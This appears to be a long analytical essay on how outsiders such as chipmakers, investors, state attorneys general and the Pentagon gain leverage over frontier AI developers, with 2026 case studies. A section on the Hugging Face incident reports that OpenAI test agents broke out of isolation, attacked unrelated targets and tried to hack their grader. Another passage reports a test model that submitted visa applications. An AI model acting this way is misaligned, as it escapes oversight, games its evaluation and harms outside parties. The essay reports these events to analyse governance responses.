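Machines have taken over human tasks before, and people have moved on to new ones. Mohseni accepts that if new tasks keep appearing, controllers may never stop depending on people. Carvalho doubts that the pattern will continue, because machines that replaced muscle pushed people into work that required more thought, and AI is now taking over the thinking as well. Even if some human tasks remain, they have to be valuable enough for people to bargain with. If losing all human cooperation would reduce controllers' output by only 5 percent, θ would be 0.95, and people who needed a fifth of the resources could not get them by offering to work.

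Slow progress in robotics is a better reason to expect the dependence to last, at least for a while. Drago and Laine think robotics is further behind than AI for office work. Until robotics catches up, controllers would still need electricians, drivers, builders and most of their soldiers, and some of these workers might gain leverage as demand for their skills grew. Officials and office workers would lose their leverage first. The public might then still be able to strike effectively, but it would have lost the insiders who could refuse an order or leak a document, so it might not find out about a project in time to stop it.

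A very rich economy could also let a controller provide for people with a small share of its resources. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive in people's hands, they could live as well as before on 1 percent of them. A deal that good would remain possible until θ reached 0.99, provided that 1 percent was also enough to sustain their work. But however rich the economy, if θ = 1 and conflict caused no losses, a controller who cares about nobody else would still lose by giving anything away.

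Most real controllers probably care about other people to some extent, and growth reduces how much they need to care. Mohseni calculates how much weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, a fully independent party with all the bargaining power must place on human welfare for people to do as well as before. If the party's capability is 100, the required weight is about 0.98 when *s* is 5 and 0.73 when *s* is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units used for each side's gains, but the required weight falls as *s* rises.

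Generosity that costs the controllers of AI little gives people an income but no veto. Mohseni agrees that people who want only consumption would be cheap to satisfy, but finds that those who also want to be able to correct the AI need more goodwill from it, and more still if their corrections are likely to work. People who want a veto may likewise need more goodwill from whoever controls the AI. Someone who could easily afford to double everyone's income might still refuse to let them vote on how to use the AI, because the vote could stop the projects he cares about most.

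## Dependence on investors, chipmakers, cloud providers and governments

A frontier developer that no longer needed human staff would still need money, chips, data centres, electricity and legal permission to operate. Every developer gets at least some of these from outsiders today, and an outsider could in principle withhold them unless the developer agreed to share power. For the threat to work, the developer must have trouble finding another supplier. The supplier must also want a share in decisions more than a higher price, and few seem to.

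### When a supplier has leverage

According to Mohseni's Proposition 8, if a controller can buy an input from any of several identical, competing groups, each group ends up with only what it would have had without a deal, no matter how much the controller depends on the input.

Suppose a developer would earn 100 with a data centre and nothing without one, and the owner could rent the building to another customer for 10. If there is only one owner, and it splits the surplus of 90 evenly with the developer, the rent is 55 (10 plus 45). If a second owner has an identical data centre, the two undercut each other until the rent falls to 10, because the developer still needs a data centre but does not need either owner in particular. The rent can return to 55 if the owners negotiate as one. If they stay separate but the second refuses to go below 30, the first can charge almost 30, so a supplier's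 leverage depends on how good the buyer's next option is.

Competition among buyers, unlike competition among suppliers, strengthens a supplier's bargaining position. Mohseni shows that when several AIs bid for the same human partner, they raise the human's share until the winning AI is no better off than if it had lost. A sole supplier with many rival customers therefore has the strongest position.

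Whoever controls the input also keeps the gains. If a chipmaker forced a developer to accept a veto, for example, the chipmaker would hold that veto. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small elite that controls computing and its supply chain stays better off than it was before AI, without any goodwill from the AI, until the AI hardly depends on people. The rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict, so it depends on goodwill much earlier. Mohseni concludes that control of computing is a question of who benefits as well as of safety.

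The proposition assumes that any one supplier could meet the buyer's whole demand. When every data centre is full, suppliers can't undercut one another, so even an ordinary supplier has leverage until someone builds more capacity.

### Chips, data centres and electricity

The table lists the main holders of each input, with rough estimates of how long a large developer would need to replace one of them.

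| Input | Main holders | Time to replace one | What holders mostly want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Stock-market investors, technology companies, lenders | Weeks or months | Returns, and customers for their own products |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type | A decade or more | Sales to chipmakers |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, well ahead of Samsung and Intel | Several years | Large, steady orders |
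| Chip design | Nvidia, with AMD, Google, Amazon and Broadcom as alternatives | Months to years | Sales and market share |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and some smaller firms | Months with spare capacity, otherwise years | Long contracts |
| Electricity | Local utilities and grid operators | Often years | Payment for new lines and power stations |
| Legal permission | National, state and local governments | No substitute except moving | Security, jobs, safety, votes |

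ASML and TSMC come closest to being chokepoints. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture nearly all the leading AI chips, including the ones that Nvidia and Google design. ASML does not sell to AI developers, so it would have to persuade TSMC to turn away orders to put pressure on one. Both companies earn more when developers buy more chips, so they have little reason to risk a sale over how a developer governs itself. Governments can force such firms to refuse a customer, but they have mostly used this power against rival countries, through export controls.

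An electric utility usually has a monopoly in its own area, but the United States has thousands of utilities, so a developer that fails to get power in one place can try another. Moving may delay it by years, because a large new grid connection takes so long. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes the capacity a developer has contracted for from the capacity that is powered, permitted and running.

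Public opposition could make permits harder to get. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) suggests that AI contributed to large gains by Democrats sceptical of data centres in the US midterm elections of November 2026. But a county that refuses a permit is usually worried about noise, water or electricity bills, and another county can approve the project instead. A state or national limit would be much harder to avoid, and a legislature that imposed one could ask for more than solutions to these local problems.

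### Renting computing or designing chips

Anthropic rents most of its computing. Its prospectus lists $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). That is about 11 times its annualized revenue in late October, which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts at $81 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, so most of the commitment is for capacity it has not yet used.

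Some of Anthropic's computing suppliers are also its rivals. Google supplies it with up to a million of its own chips while developing the competing Gemini models. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, rents Anthropic capacity in two clusters of data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can cancel, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A rival that can cancel has leverage, but it would more plausibly use it to raise the price or slow Anthropic down than to give anyone else a vote.

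Anthropic protects itself by spreading its business across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, which Morningstar's analyst thinks gives it more room for error than a smaller developer has. Proposition 8 implies this defence, but it works slowly because engineers have to adapt software to different chips and a new provider may have no spare capacity. The size of the commitments also protects Anthropic, because a cloud provider that has built data centres for one customer would lose a great deal by cutting it off. Few people would therefore believe a threat to do so over a board seat.

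Google, by contrast, designs its own AI chips, runs them in its own data centres and can pay for them largely out of advertising revenue, so no cloud provider can shut down its AI work. It still relies on TSMC to manufacture the chips, on other firms for memory and on utilities for power. These suppliers are harder to replace than the chip designers and cloud providers it no longer has to depend on.

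An outsider seeking a share of power would have more sources of leverage over Anthropic than over Google. But most of that leverage is held by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are controllers themselves. If Google used its position as Anthropic's cloud provider, investor and chip designer to win a veto over the company, two of the world's leading developers would answer partly to the same people, and power over AI would become more concentrated.

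### Investors and the stock market

Anthropic went public in November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock-market listing, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia invested $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and TSMC's investment arm $500 million. All seven sell chips, memory or cloud services, so they may get some of the money back through Anthropic's orders.

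Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and $131 billion on hand. He attributes its reported loss of about $80 billion to an accounting effect of its own rising share price. The two share sales brought in about $105 billion after fees. Together with the cash on hand, this covers roughly a quarter of the committed infrastructure spending. The remaining $665 billion or so would have to come from future revenue, borrowing or further share sales. Chief executive Dario Amodei has said he hopes to use debt.

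If growth stalled, investors and lenders could demand a great deal in return for their money. They could not do so in November, when Anthropic increased the number of shares on sale by about 19 percent and priced them above its initial price range, so an investor who demanded a say in safety decisions would have lost the shares to someone who did not.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares that separate cash-flow rights (claims to a share of profits) from control rights (claims to take part in decisions or block them).

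| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including chip and cloud companies | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company set up by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
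| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders own about 10 percent of the company, according to The Korea Times, but they win every general vote if they agree among themselves. They also hold Class A shares, so outside investors have less than the 49.9 percent in the table. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Dario Amodei cannot decide alone.

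The business partners paid $83 a share, the same price as the public, and got no votes. Either they care little about votes or they think a permanent minority's votes are worth very little. Their shares also convert to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so they lose nothing on resale. Either way, companies that supply Anthropic's chips and data centres had a chance to bargain for control rights and took shares without them.

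The trust is a more serious check on paper. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly but can replace most of the directors. Mowshowitz is more skeptical. He thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. To him, the trust looks suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says that once most founders have left, the board will split into three groups with overlapping three-year terms. No single election could then replace most of the directors.

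The listing has given outsiders information and money but very little control. Investors now see Anthropic's finances and its rules for choosing directors, and they can sue if the company misleads them. The filing does not give the public the right to see safety tests before a release. The share classes may still be better than the usual arrangement, because ordinary shareholders might well push the company to release models faster. Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. But the rules that stop shareholders from overriding the founders on safety apply even when the founders are wrong.

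OpenAI may go public next. PitchBook (2026) reports that the company has filed confidentially for a listing, which could come as early as 2027, according to Khaleej Times. Its structure already came out of a long negotiation with outsiders.

### What outsiders obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. It then proposed a recapitalisation, a change in who owns and controls the business, that would make it easier to earn profits for investors. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and had its headquarters in California. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities and can go to court to protect charitable assets. OpenAI could not take its plan to a friendlier attorney general in a third state, so these two officials were in a position to hold up this particular decision.

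Pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, changed OpenAI's restructuring plan. The first version would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to create a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests.

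After reviewing the proposal for more than a year, Jennings announced on 28 October 2025 that she would not object. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee got the power to stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's board members had to be people who did not sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI also promised the nonprofit access to its models, staff and advanced research. Senior people at the corporation agreed to report to the attorneys general every quarter, and the nonprofit agreed to give them 21 days' notice of any change that would restrict its governance rights.

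California used some of its leverage for other purposes. OpenAI's first commitment in its memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025) is to keep both the nonprofit's and the corporation's headquarters in the state. This keeps OpenAI within reach of the state's officials, but also keeps jobs and tax revenue in California.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main early investor and cloud provider, bargained for commercial terms. It ended up with a stake of about 27 percent and kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its position as exclusive cloud provider and its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft probably had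 more leverage than either attorney general, since OpenAI needed its consent and its computers, but none of these terms lets it stop a release.

The attorneys general secured a veto, the third of the four levels of sharing, for OpenAI's nonprofit rather than for themselves or the public. Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was illusory, because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Requiring two board members to serve on only one board does little to address his criticism, because everyone else can sit on both.

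The agreement nevertheless resembles a pact. OpenAI got consent to a structure that lets investors profit, and in return it accepted limits that outsiders can ask a court to enforce. The attorneys general could use their approval as leverage only once, so without the right to go to court, OpenAI would have had much less reason to keep its promises to them after October 2025.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

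In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American AI companies each signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic's contract led to a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

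Anthropic could threaten only to withhold Claude for those two uses, while the Pentagon had several options. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed compelling Anthropic to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies for national defence. Days later, on 27 February 2026, President Trump instead ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The order required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

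The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other agencies can still buy it.

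Neither side has given way. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company was "definitely" still a risk.

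Each side proved able to manage without the other. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-June the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The change was quick but not immediate. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relays a report that Claude was deeply embedded in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in the bombing of Iran a month after the ban.

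The $200 million contract was worth about 0.25% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at October's rate. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has confirmed. Harris and Cho also describe a surge in public use of Claude. The pressure on contractors was therefore a much bigger threat than the loss of the contract.

Proposition 8 helps explain why Anthropic could not make the Pentagon accept its two limits. Anthropic was one of several suppliers, and others were willing to sell. Its position would have been stronger if all the leading developers had refused to sell without the same limits, although an agreement to do so might have raised problems under competition law.

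The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use of Anthropic's models and never asked for a share in the company's decisions about training or releasing them. If it had won completely, power would have shifted from a private company to a government, and the public would have gained no new way to object to surveillance or autonomous weapons. A government can use leverage over a developer to obtain a safety veto, as the two attorneys general did, or to remove an existing one.

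## Crises and accidents as pressure to concede

A ruler who can keep paying his supporters can often outlast protests. Haggard and Kaufman, in *The Political Economy of Democratic Transitions* (1995), compared how economic crises affected such rulers in twelve Latin American and Asian countries. An authoritarian government buys loyalty with cheap credit, public contracts, jobs in state companies and good pay for officers. In a deep slump it has less to hand out, and members of the ruling group start fighting over what is left. Business owners who tolerated the regime because it protected their profits lose that reason, and some join the opposition.

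Ferdinand Marcos's government in the Philippines suspended repayments on its foreign debt in October 1983, two months after the murder of the opposition leader Benigno Aquino. Output fell by about 7 percent in each of the next two years, and business people marched against Marcos in Manila's financial district. He called an early election for February 1986, claimed to have won it, and fled the country that month after part of the army changed sides.

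Other rulers outlasted their crises. Chile's output fell by more than a tenth in 1982 and large protests followed, but Augusto Pinochet stayed in power until 1990. He left while the economy was growing fast, after losing a referendum that his own constitution required. Mexico could no longer service its foreign debt in 1982, but its ruling party held the presidency until 2000.

Haggard and Kaufman devote a chapter to regimes that survived crises and withdrew in good times, and they argue that rulers who leave this way keep more control over the terms of their exit. Marcos left with no agreement at all, whereas Pinochet remained commander of the army for another eight years. All twelve countries eventually moved towards democracy, so the comparison is better evidence on how a crisis affects the terms of an exit than on how often it causes one. A pact seems most likely when a crisis is bad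 enough to make the ruler negotiate but leaves him with something to trade.

### A funding collapse and a serious accident

Haggard and Kaufman wrote about governments, so their argument applies to AI companies only by analogy. The nearest equivalent of a slump is a collapse in funding. Anthropic, for example, has cash for only about a quarter of the infrastructure spending it has committed to. If investors and lenders stopped funding it, cloud providers might demand payment in advance, and researchers who hold much of their wealth in company shares might leave. The company would then have to accept worse terms from anyone who could rescue it.

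But the rescuer would choose the terms, so the public would gain a say only if the rescuer wanted it to have one. A larger rival could buy the company, which would further concentrate power over AI. A government could lend it money in return for control, as the United States did in 2008 when it took 79.9 percent of the insurer AIG.

A serious accident would change what voters and officials were willing to do to the developer, even if it cost the company no money at first. The state might then take over without bargaining. Within ten weeks of the attacks of September 2001, Congress moved airport security screening from private contractors to a new federal agency. The contractors lost the work, and passengers got no new say in how the government ran screening.

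The earlier bargaining example, in which the developer got 70 of the 100 units and the government 30, shows the difference. If a funding collapse cut the developer's outcome without a deal from 50 to 20 and left the government's at 10, the split would be 55 and 45. If instead an accident made the public willing to accept a government takeover, which would give the government 60 and leave the developer with 5, the split would be 22.5 and 77.5. The developer would lose far more than in the funding collapse, but everything it lost would go to the government. If the government could get 95 by taking over, there would be no surplus left to split and it would have no reason to bargain.

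### The Hugging Face attack and the training pauses

The second half of 2026 offers a small test of whether an accident creates pressure to concede. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

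In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He added that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

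Both companies slowed some of their work. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. After further incidents, OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

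These decisions delayed the companies and probably cost them revenue. But they were policy concessions rather than parts of a pact, because each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and no regulator ordered a pause or had to approve the restart.

### Amodei's proposal and the embedded evaluators

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that some employees of frontier developers had already asked for ways to slow AI development, in an open letter that Anthropic endorsed. Amodei argued that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had greatly sped up progress since about the summer, and that companies had to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He stressed that slowing down did not mean halting training.

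He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to that of employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

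Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Elon Musk endorsed the call to pace frontier AI development but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

The evaluators were a smaller concession than one Amodei had recently asked the government to impose. In June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, he wanted a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. His September essay compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for agencies that can order a bank to stop a practice or remove its executives. Evaluators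 can only report what they find and leave others to act on it. Amodei's defence, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is that laws take time and companies should set standards in the meantime.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the July attack, had begun work inside the company. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public without revealing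 the redacted material.

METR appears to have won some of this by bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. One of its sources said Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. The companies needed an evaluator that outsiders would believe, and METR could refuse to put its name to a review it could not publish. METR would have less leverage if Anthropic found several equally credible evaluators, and Anthropic is already in early talks with other organisations. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has a narrower assignment and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

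Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers have done some good by letting evaluators in but have not given them the full access that "employee-like" implied. He attributes this to the developers' wish to protect their intellectual property. The developers also choose their own evaluators, so a company that disliked critical reports could look for a more lenient reviewer next time.

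### The federal response

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, was also investigating AI developers. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which case the disclosure did not prompt it. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, but it does not license AI models and would normally need a court order to stop a release.

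President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that commits the companies to four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes them:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining access to systems they should not reach.
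2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Only the auditor comes from outside the company, and the company hires it. The Accord does not let the auditor or the government block a model. It says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023 without a comparable accident, so the July attack may have contributed less to the Accord than the timing suggests.

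Under the Accord, the signatories will also meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise competition-law concerns, because private plaintiffs are already suing over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A joint slowdown would therefore be legally risky even for companies that wanted one.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC head Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel chief Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has no statutory authority. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the initial announcements that gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord.

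The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That week its leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated". The first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

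Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. Anthropic's reports could also give him material to use against it in its dispute with the Pentagon, so the company may have reason to report as little as it can. An agency that has no dispute with Anthropic might learn more if it ran the system instead.

On 3 December members of the Force met the six signatories to discuss implementing the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from the White House statement. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing the internal controls. They also committed that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have an independent board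 committee meet to review compliance. CNA's account mentions no penalty for missing a date.

### What the companies gave up

The table sorts these steps by the four levels of sharing: information, money, a veto and joint decision.

| Step | What outsiders received | Level of sharing | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | Nothing beyond public announcements | None | The company |
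| METR's work inside Anthropic | Access to internal systems and a right to publish | Information | Anthropic or METR |
| OpenAI's evaluator pledge | A promise of similar access | Information, once OpenAI carries it out | OpenAI |
| FTC inquiry | Power to demand documents, which the companies did not concede | Information | The FTC |
| Accord: external auditors | Access to assess safety controls | Information | The company |
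| Accord: internal controls, teams and board committees | Nothing directly | None | The company |
| Incident reports to the Force | Early warnings for the federal government | Information | The company or the government |

None of these steps gave anyone outside the companies money, a vote, or the power to stop a training run or a release. OpenAI's nonprofit could already stop a release under the 2025 settlement, and the government kept its existing powers, such as those under the Defense Production Act.

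Information can still help outsiders gain power. If METR reported that a company had broken its published safety rules, investors or state officials might be able to sue, and legislators would have evidence for a stricter law. But somebody would have to act on the report, and the company could release its next model first.

The attack did not cause a funding collapse, and Anthropic's record share sale came only four months later. A company with that much money on offer can afford to slow down for a few weeks and does not need to give anyone a veto in exchange for financial help. The attack was also small, so it is weak evidence about what companies or governments would do after an accident that killed people.

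The federal government also asked for very little. In a normal pact the opposition demands limits and the rulers resist, but in 2026 some of the controllers asked for limits and the president ruled out regulation. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable.

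A company might prefer such a law to a voluntary concession because the law would also bind its rivals, and it may hope to influence the details. Mowshowitz supports many of the proposals but asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. He thinks a company could easily game the requirement if it wanted to. Unless the law gives an outsider the authority to reject a report and hold back the model, it would only make today's voluntary disclosures compulsory.

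The Acemoglu–Robinson model suggests that outsiders should ask for lasting rights while pressure is high. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would write many of the Accord's principles into law. The Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, seven months after the attack.

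## Splits inside AI companies and governments

Outside pressure produces a pact only if someone in the ruling group wants a deal and can make the rest of the group keep it. In January 1989 Jaruzelski and several allies had to threaten to resign before the Communist Party's Central Committee would accept talks with Solidarity. Softliners can rarely beat the hardliners without outside help, and they have little to show their colleagues unless the opposition offers something in return.

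### When reformers and moderates agree

The political scientist Adam Przeworski modelled this problem as a game in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), summarised on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes. The regime is split into hardliners and reformers (his word for softliners), and the opposition into moderates and radicals. Reformers can side with the hardliners or the moderates, and moderates can side with the reformers or the radicals. The table ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the reformers' ranking first and the moderates' second.

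| | Moderates side with radicals | Moderates side with reformers |
|---|---|---|
| Reformers side with hardliners | Old regime survives unchanged: 2, 1 | Regime survives with concessions: 4, 2 |
| Reformers side with moderates | Democracy without guarantees: 1, 4 | Democracy with guarantees: 3, 3 |

Whatever the moderates do, the reformers get a higher payoff by siding with the hardliners (2 instead of 1, or 4 instead of 3). Moderates who expect this accept the concessions rather than leave the old regime unchanged, so democracy does not come about.

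Suppose instead that reformers prefer democracy with guarantees to a regime with concessions, perhaps because they expect to win votes. Moderates might also come to prefer democracy with guarantees to democracy without them. The next table swaps each group's top two outcomes and leaves the other rankings unchanged.

| Reformers' first choice | Moderates' first choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regime with concessions | Democracy without guarantees | Regime with concessions |
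| Regime with concessions | Democracy with guarantees | Regime with concessions |
| Democracy with guarantees | Democracy without guarantees | No stable outcome |
| Democracy with guarantees | Democracy with guarantees | Democracy with guarantees |

If the reformers alone change their minds, they still cannot trust the moderates. Once the reformers open the system, the moderates do best by joining the radicals and dropping the guarantees. Reformers who foresee this stay with the hardliners. If the game were repeated, the moderates might keep their word so that the reformers would cooperate next time, but a regime normally ends only once.

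Przeworski suggests two solutions. Radicals could accept a limited democracy for now and work within it. Or moderates could come to fear the radicals more than the reformers and agree to protect the reformers by undemocratic means, such as keeping the army outside civilian control. He considers these solutions unstable because a later majority can undo the guarantees. The army knows this, so the more democratic the new system is, the higher the risk of an immediate coup.

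### The roles inside an AI company

By analogy, hardliners in an AI company would be executives or investors who reject every outside limit, and reformers would be those who might accept some. Among outsiders, moderates would let the founders keep their shares and much of their authority in exchange for a veto, while radicals would ban advanced AI or nationalise the companies.

In 2026 frontier developers promised access to outside evaluators but kept every decision about training and release, which is roughly the result in the first table, a regime with concessions. Reformers inside a company would go further only if they expected to do better under shared control. For instance, a director who kept losing arguments about safety might welcome an outside veto that she could use against her colleagues.

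But softliners in an AI company may want something different from softliners in a dictatorship. In an earlier paper, *Some problems in the study of the transition to democracy*, Przeworski suggests classifying the groups by attitude to risk. Softliners and moderates avoid risk, while hardliners and the most demanding members of the opposition are insensitive to it. A softliner in a dictatorship often fears an overthrow, which sharing power makes less likely. A researcher at an AI company may instead fear that AI will escape human control. Slower development would reduce that danger, but sharing control might not. She could therefore support a slowdown without wanting to share control with outsiders, especially if she thinks her own company is the safest place for decisions about AI.

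An AI researcher who resigns can also join a rival company, often for more money, whereas a minister who breaks with a dictator usually cannot take his skills to another dictatorship. This gives AI company staff leverage, and the largest group to use it so far did so against a board that was trying to control the company's chief executive.

### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023 a nonprofit board governed all of OpenAI. It had six members: Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three independent directors who held no equity. Any four could remove a director or dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November Sutskever and the independent directors dismissed Altman, and the board said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (OpenAI, 2023).

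By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Some investors were considering legal action. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. The letter, quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, said Microsoft had places for everyone.

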